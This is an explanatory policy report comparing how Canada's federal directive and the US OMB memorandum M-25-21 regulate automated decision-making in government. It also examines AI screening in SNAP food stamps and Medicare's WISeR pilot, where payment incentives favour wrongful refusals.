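The federal governments of Canada and the United States reserve their strictest safeguards for decisions with serious effects, whereas Italy keeps an official in charge of every administrative decision that involves AI. The Canadian rules sort systems into four levels and require a human to make the final decision only at the top two. The US rules have a single threshold, above which AI counts as "high-impact".

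### Which systems Canada's directive covers

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and amended it in June 2025. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, although the consultancy Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* describes it as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software.

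The directive covers software that replaces or assists an official's judgement at any point in a decision, even if the software only follows fixed rules. This includes software that estimates the probability of fraud or summarises an applicant's information for the official who decides. The EU AI Act may exempt such summaries.

The directive does not cover simple calculations or clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Unlike the EU AI Act, it would probably still cover a Canadian version of Robodebt, because no law prescribed Robodebt's averaging and the software replaced officers' inquiries.

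The directive also exempts systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020, until they change them significantly. Other existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI regulation.

### From answers to a level

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department scores its own system with an online questionnaire. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. Almost two-thirds of the points are for the data the system uses (55 points) and the effects of its decisions (52). The rest are for the project, the system's design, the algorithm and the type of decision.

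Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover safeguards such as audit trails, consultation and appeals. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, published an assessment that gave a system 54 risk points and 37 safeguard points. A 15% deduction lowered the risk score to 45.9, which the department rounded to 46, placing the system at Level II. The department must have used a version of the questionnaire with fewer than 75 safeguard points available, because 37 out of 75 would not earn the deduction. With the same totals today, the system would keep its 54 risk points, or 32% of the maximum, and still be at Level II.

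The deduction matters more for a system near a boundary. Suppose a model that recommends whether to stop disability payments earns these risk points:

| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Project | 12 |
| System | 8 |
| Algorithm | 7 |
| Decision | 8 |
| Impact | 30 |
| Data | 25 |
| Total | 90 |

A score of 90 risk points is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 60 safeguard points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where software may decide alone. Any system with 86 to 99 risk points can drop a level this way. The deduction encourages departments to build good safeguards, but an audit trail is a poor substitute for having an official read the file before someone loses a disability payment.

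The scoring has two other weaknesses. First, a system with the maximum points for both impact and type of decision would get only 60 points, or 36%, from those areas, so severe effects on people cannot put it in Level III unless it also scores points elsewhere. Second, departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that has never studied whether its decisions are reversible could therefore get a lower risk score than one that knows they are not.

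### What each level requires

The table shows the requirements in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 amendments, alongside the score for each level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Minor and brief | Moderate and short-term | Serious and hard to reverse | Very serious and irreversible |
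| Final decision | Software or a human | Software or a human | A human | A human |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General, online | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

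The 2023 version already included the rule on final decisions, and Button confirms that human intervention is still mandatory only from Level III. But Button reports that deputy ministers, the top officials in their departments, must also approve Level II systems. At every level, departments must test the data and model for accuracy and bias before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

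At the two lower levels, people check the system's quality and can override it, but nobody has to read each case. At the two higher levels, the draft requires people to review the software's results for accuracy and appropriateness, and to have recurring training on technical matters such as machine learning. The draft sets no minimum time for a review.

Peer reviewers can be paid contractors or come from universities, other public bodies or non-governmental organisations. A Level III system needs only one reviewer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest. The draft guide also had them examine the department's questionnaire, which could expose an implausibly low score.

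At Level II and above, someone refused a benefit should learn the main factors behind the software's output and how officials used it. Unlike the GDPR's right to information about the software's logic, this applies even when an official takes a real part in the decision.

The draft also requires departments to record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults.

### Compliance and consequences

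Departments were slow to publish assessments. They had completed only two by 2021, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*. By 2024 they had published 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many systems needed an assessment.

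A federal AI register that opened in November 2025 provides some of the missing information. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed its 409 systems from 42 institutions. Departments use 86% of these systems internally for efficiency. The entries describe what each system can do, who built it and what data it uses, but reveal little about the training and judgement of the staff who use it. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than a source of decisions that people can contest.

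The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let the Treasury Board respond to violations with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. It referred to a separate framework that covered consequences for institutions and individuals. The 2024 draft removed this section and instead assigned the government's chief information officer to monitor departments and recommend improvements. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the final amendments strengthened the accountability of senior officials. But Button notes that the directive has no independent enforcement, so an applicant cannot count on an outside body to correct a department's score.

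### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of high-impact AI, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*. The law and lobbying group ML Strategies explains that AI is high-impact if its output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, health, housing or access to government programmes.

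To meet the memorandum's threshold, the output must be a "principal" basis for the decision. The Canadian directive can cover a score that is only one of several things an official considers, but a US agency could argue that such a score is not a principal basis.

Agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its likely effects before using it. They must then monitor it, train its operators and arrange human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to apply these practices to existing systems and must stop using any system that does not comply, unless they have a waiver.

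An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must also promote AI in the agency, which creates a conflict of interest. Publishing the reasons for waivers would make poorly justified waivers easier to detect. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that the memorandum includes transparency requirements.

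Hunton lists waivers among the differences from the 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the earlier memorandum already had a waiver process. The federation considers the 2025 rules similar in many respects but more flexible, because they leave more to each agency. The 2025 version merged the separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. The 2024 version also required agencies, where practicable, to notify people of adverse decisions and let them opt for a human instead of AI. The 2025 version dropped the right to opt out, so people may now be able to reach a human only on appeal.

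OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list each high-impact use separately in their annual AI inventories. Like the EU's database, an inventory can show that a system exists, but judging how well people oversee it would also require test results and records of how reviewers handled its mistakes.

### State laws and the federal campaign against them

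M-25-21 applies to federal agencies, but states run many benefit programmes. Spatola cites a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, on the rules that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing for their agencies. Between them, these states use inventories, impact assessments, central supervision and human review. Montana's 2025 law, for example, requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations.

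Colorado went further by also regulating private companies. Its 2024 law promised notice, an explanation and human review of automated decisions in certain sectors. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by one of Elon Musk's companies against the Colorado law, and the state cut the law back within weeks, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece The Contrarian published that June. No court had ruled on the law by then.

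The Contrarian attributes Colorado's retreat to the lawsuit and the threat of losing federal money. Other reasons probably contributed, because Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, before the White House order.

The order is less of a threat to state rules for public agencies. It also called for a national law to override state AI laws, but with an exception for lawful state rules on how state governments buy and use AI. Montana could therefore probably keep its requirement for human review even if Congress passed such a law.

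### Food stamps and errors that cost the state money

Marketplace reported in November 2026 that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI to find mistakes in applications for food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP). The main reason is a 2025 federal law that makes states with high error rates pay part of the benefits. From October 2027, a state's share is due to be 5% if its error rate is at least 6%, 10% if at least 8%, and 15% if at least 10%.

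These thresholds mean that a small improvement can save a state a lot of money. If a state that distributes $1 billion a year reduces its error rate from 8.1% to 7.9%, it prevents $2 million in errors, but its share of the cost falls by $50 million. The law also gives states with very high error rates up to two more years before they must pay. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* calls this delay unfair to states that make fewer mistakes.

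The error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits. The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately, and they do not affect the state's share. Suppose software flags 100 doubtful applications for $300 a month each, and 60 of the applicants are eligible. If officials approve them all, the error rate will include the $12,000 a month they overpay, but if they refuse them all, it will not include the $18,000 a month that eligible people lose.

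Refusing food stamps to an eligible family does not raise the payment error rate. In one Texas case, in December 2022, Robert Austin was living in a car with his young daughter when he applied for food stamps, emergency cash and health insurance for her. They qualified, but the state's automated eligibility system refused them, according to The Contrarian.

Federal law requires state civil servants to decide whether a household qualifies for SNAP, so a human is already involved. But if managers judge those officials by the payment error rate, it is safer for them to refuse a doubtful application than to approve it. When an AI tool flags an application, officials can defend a refusal more easily and will find it harder to explain an approval that proves wrong. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that a programme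 is not successful if it pays accurately but fails to reach people who need it.

Some tools carry less of this risk. New York City uses AI to find calculation mismatches before someone processes a case, according to ArcaMax. Software that looks for mistakes in both directions can also catch underpayments. Government Executive (2026) describes a pilot tool that answers caseworkers' policy questions and cites its sources but leaves the decision to the caseworkers.

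Michigan's health department began using AI in 2026 to review more SNAP cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked for evidence that the tool worked, including on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. It also asked whether the state had federal approval and warned about the incentive to deny benefits wrongly, Michigan Public reported in *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates elsewhere see little evidence of safeguards around such tools.

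M-25-21 does not require Michigan to answer these questions, because the state runs the tool. If a tool compares an application with other government records, the federal Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 offers some protection. It bars agencies from cutting someone off because of a computer match before they have verified the match and let the person respond. The Contrarian argues that agencies rarely follow such protections properly unless someone sues.

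States could reduce the incentive to refuse by checking a random sample of refusals and counting the wrongful ones when they evaluate staff and software. Congress would have to change the cost formula to remove the state's own financial incentive.

### Medicare contractors who earn money from refusals

On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, began using AI in six states to screen certain treatments that doctors order. In this pilot, called WISeR, contractors review a treatment before it takes place or before Medicare pays for it. The Contrarian reports that Medicare pays the contractors a share of the savings from their refusals.

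Medicare says that licensed clinicians make the final decision to refuse a treatment, and the rules provide for human judgement. Clinicians have the knowledge to disagree with the software, but the company that employs them earns more when they refuse treatment.

Suppose a contractor keeps 10% of the savings, so it earns $500 by refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. If patients and doctors get only 5% of wrongful refusals overturned, and the contractor loses its $500 each time, a wrongful refusal earns it $475 on average. A fine for each overturned refusal would have to reach $9,500 to remove that profit.

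The reward for refusing could affect patients even if the contractor never tells clinicians to refuse valid requests. The contractor could give clinicians less time to investigate an AI recommendation to refuse than one to approve, or adjust the software to flag more borderline requests. Medicare can adjust contractors' pay for the quality of their reviews, but it would need to find wrongful refusals that nobody appeals. Independent clinicians could look for these by reviewing a random sample of approvals and refusals. Paying a fixed fee for each review would remove the direct reward for refusing.

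M-25-21 is more relevant to WISeR than to food stamps because WISeR is a federal programme. But its requirements for testing, training, oversight and appeals do not restrict how an agency pays its reviewers. Medicare could follow all of them and still leave contractors with a financial reason to refuse to approve treatment.

### No right to damages

Neither the Canadian directive nor M-25-21 gives people a right to damages. The directive requires departments to tell people their options for challenging a decision, and the 2024 draft added that these options should be timely, effective and easy to use.

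In Canada, someone seeking compensation generally has to sue the federal government under other law, such as negligence law. In the United States, they may be able to claim a violation of due process, as people did after Michigan's unemployment software accused them of fraud. The records that agencies must keep could help claimants in either country. If those records show that a peer reviewer or a test found a fault before launch, the agency could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.
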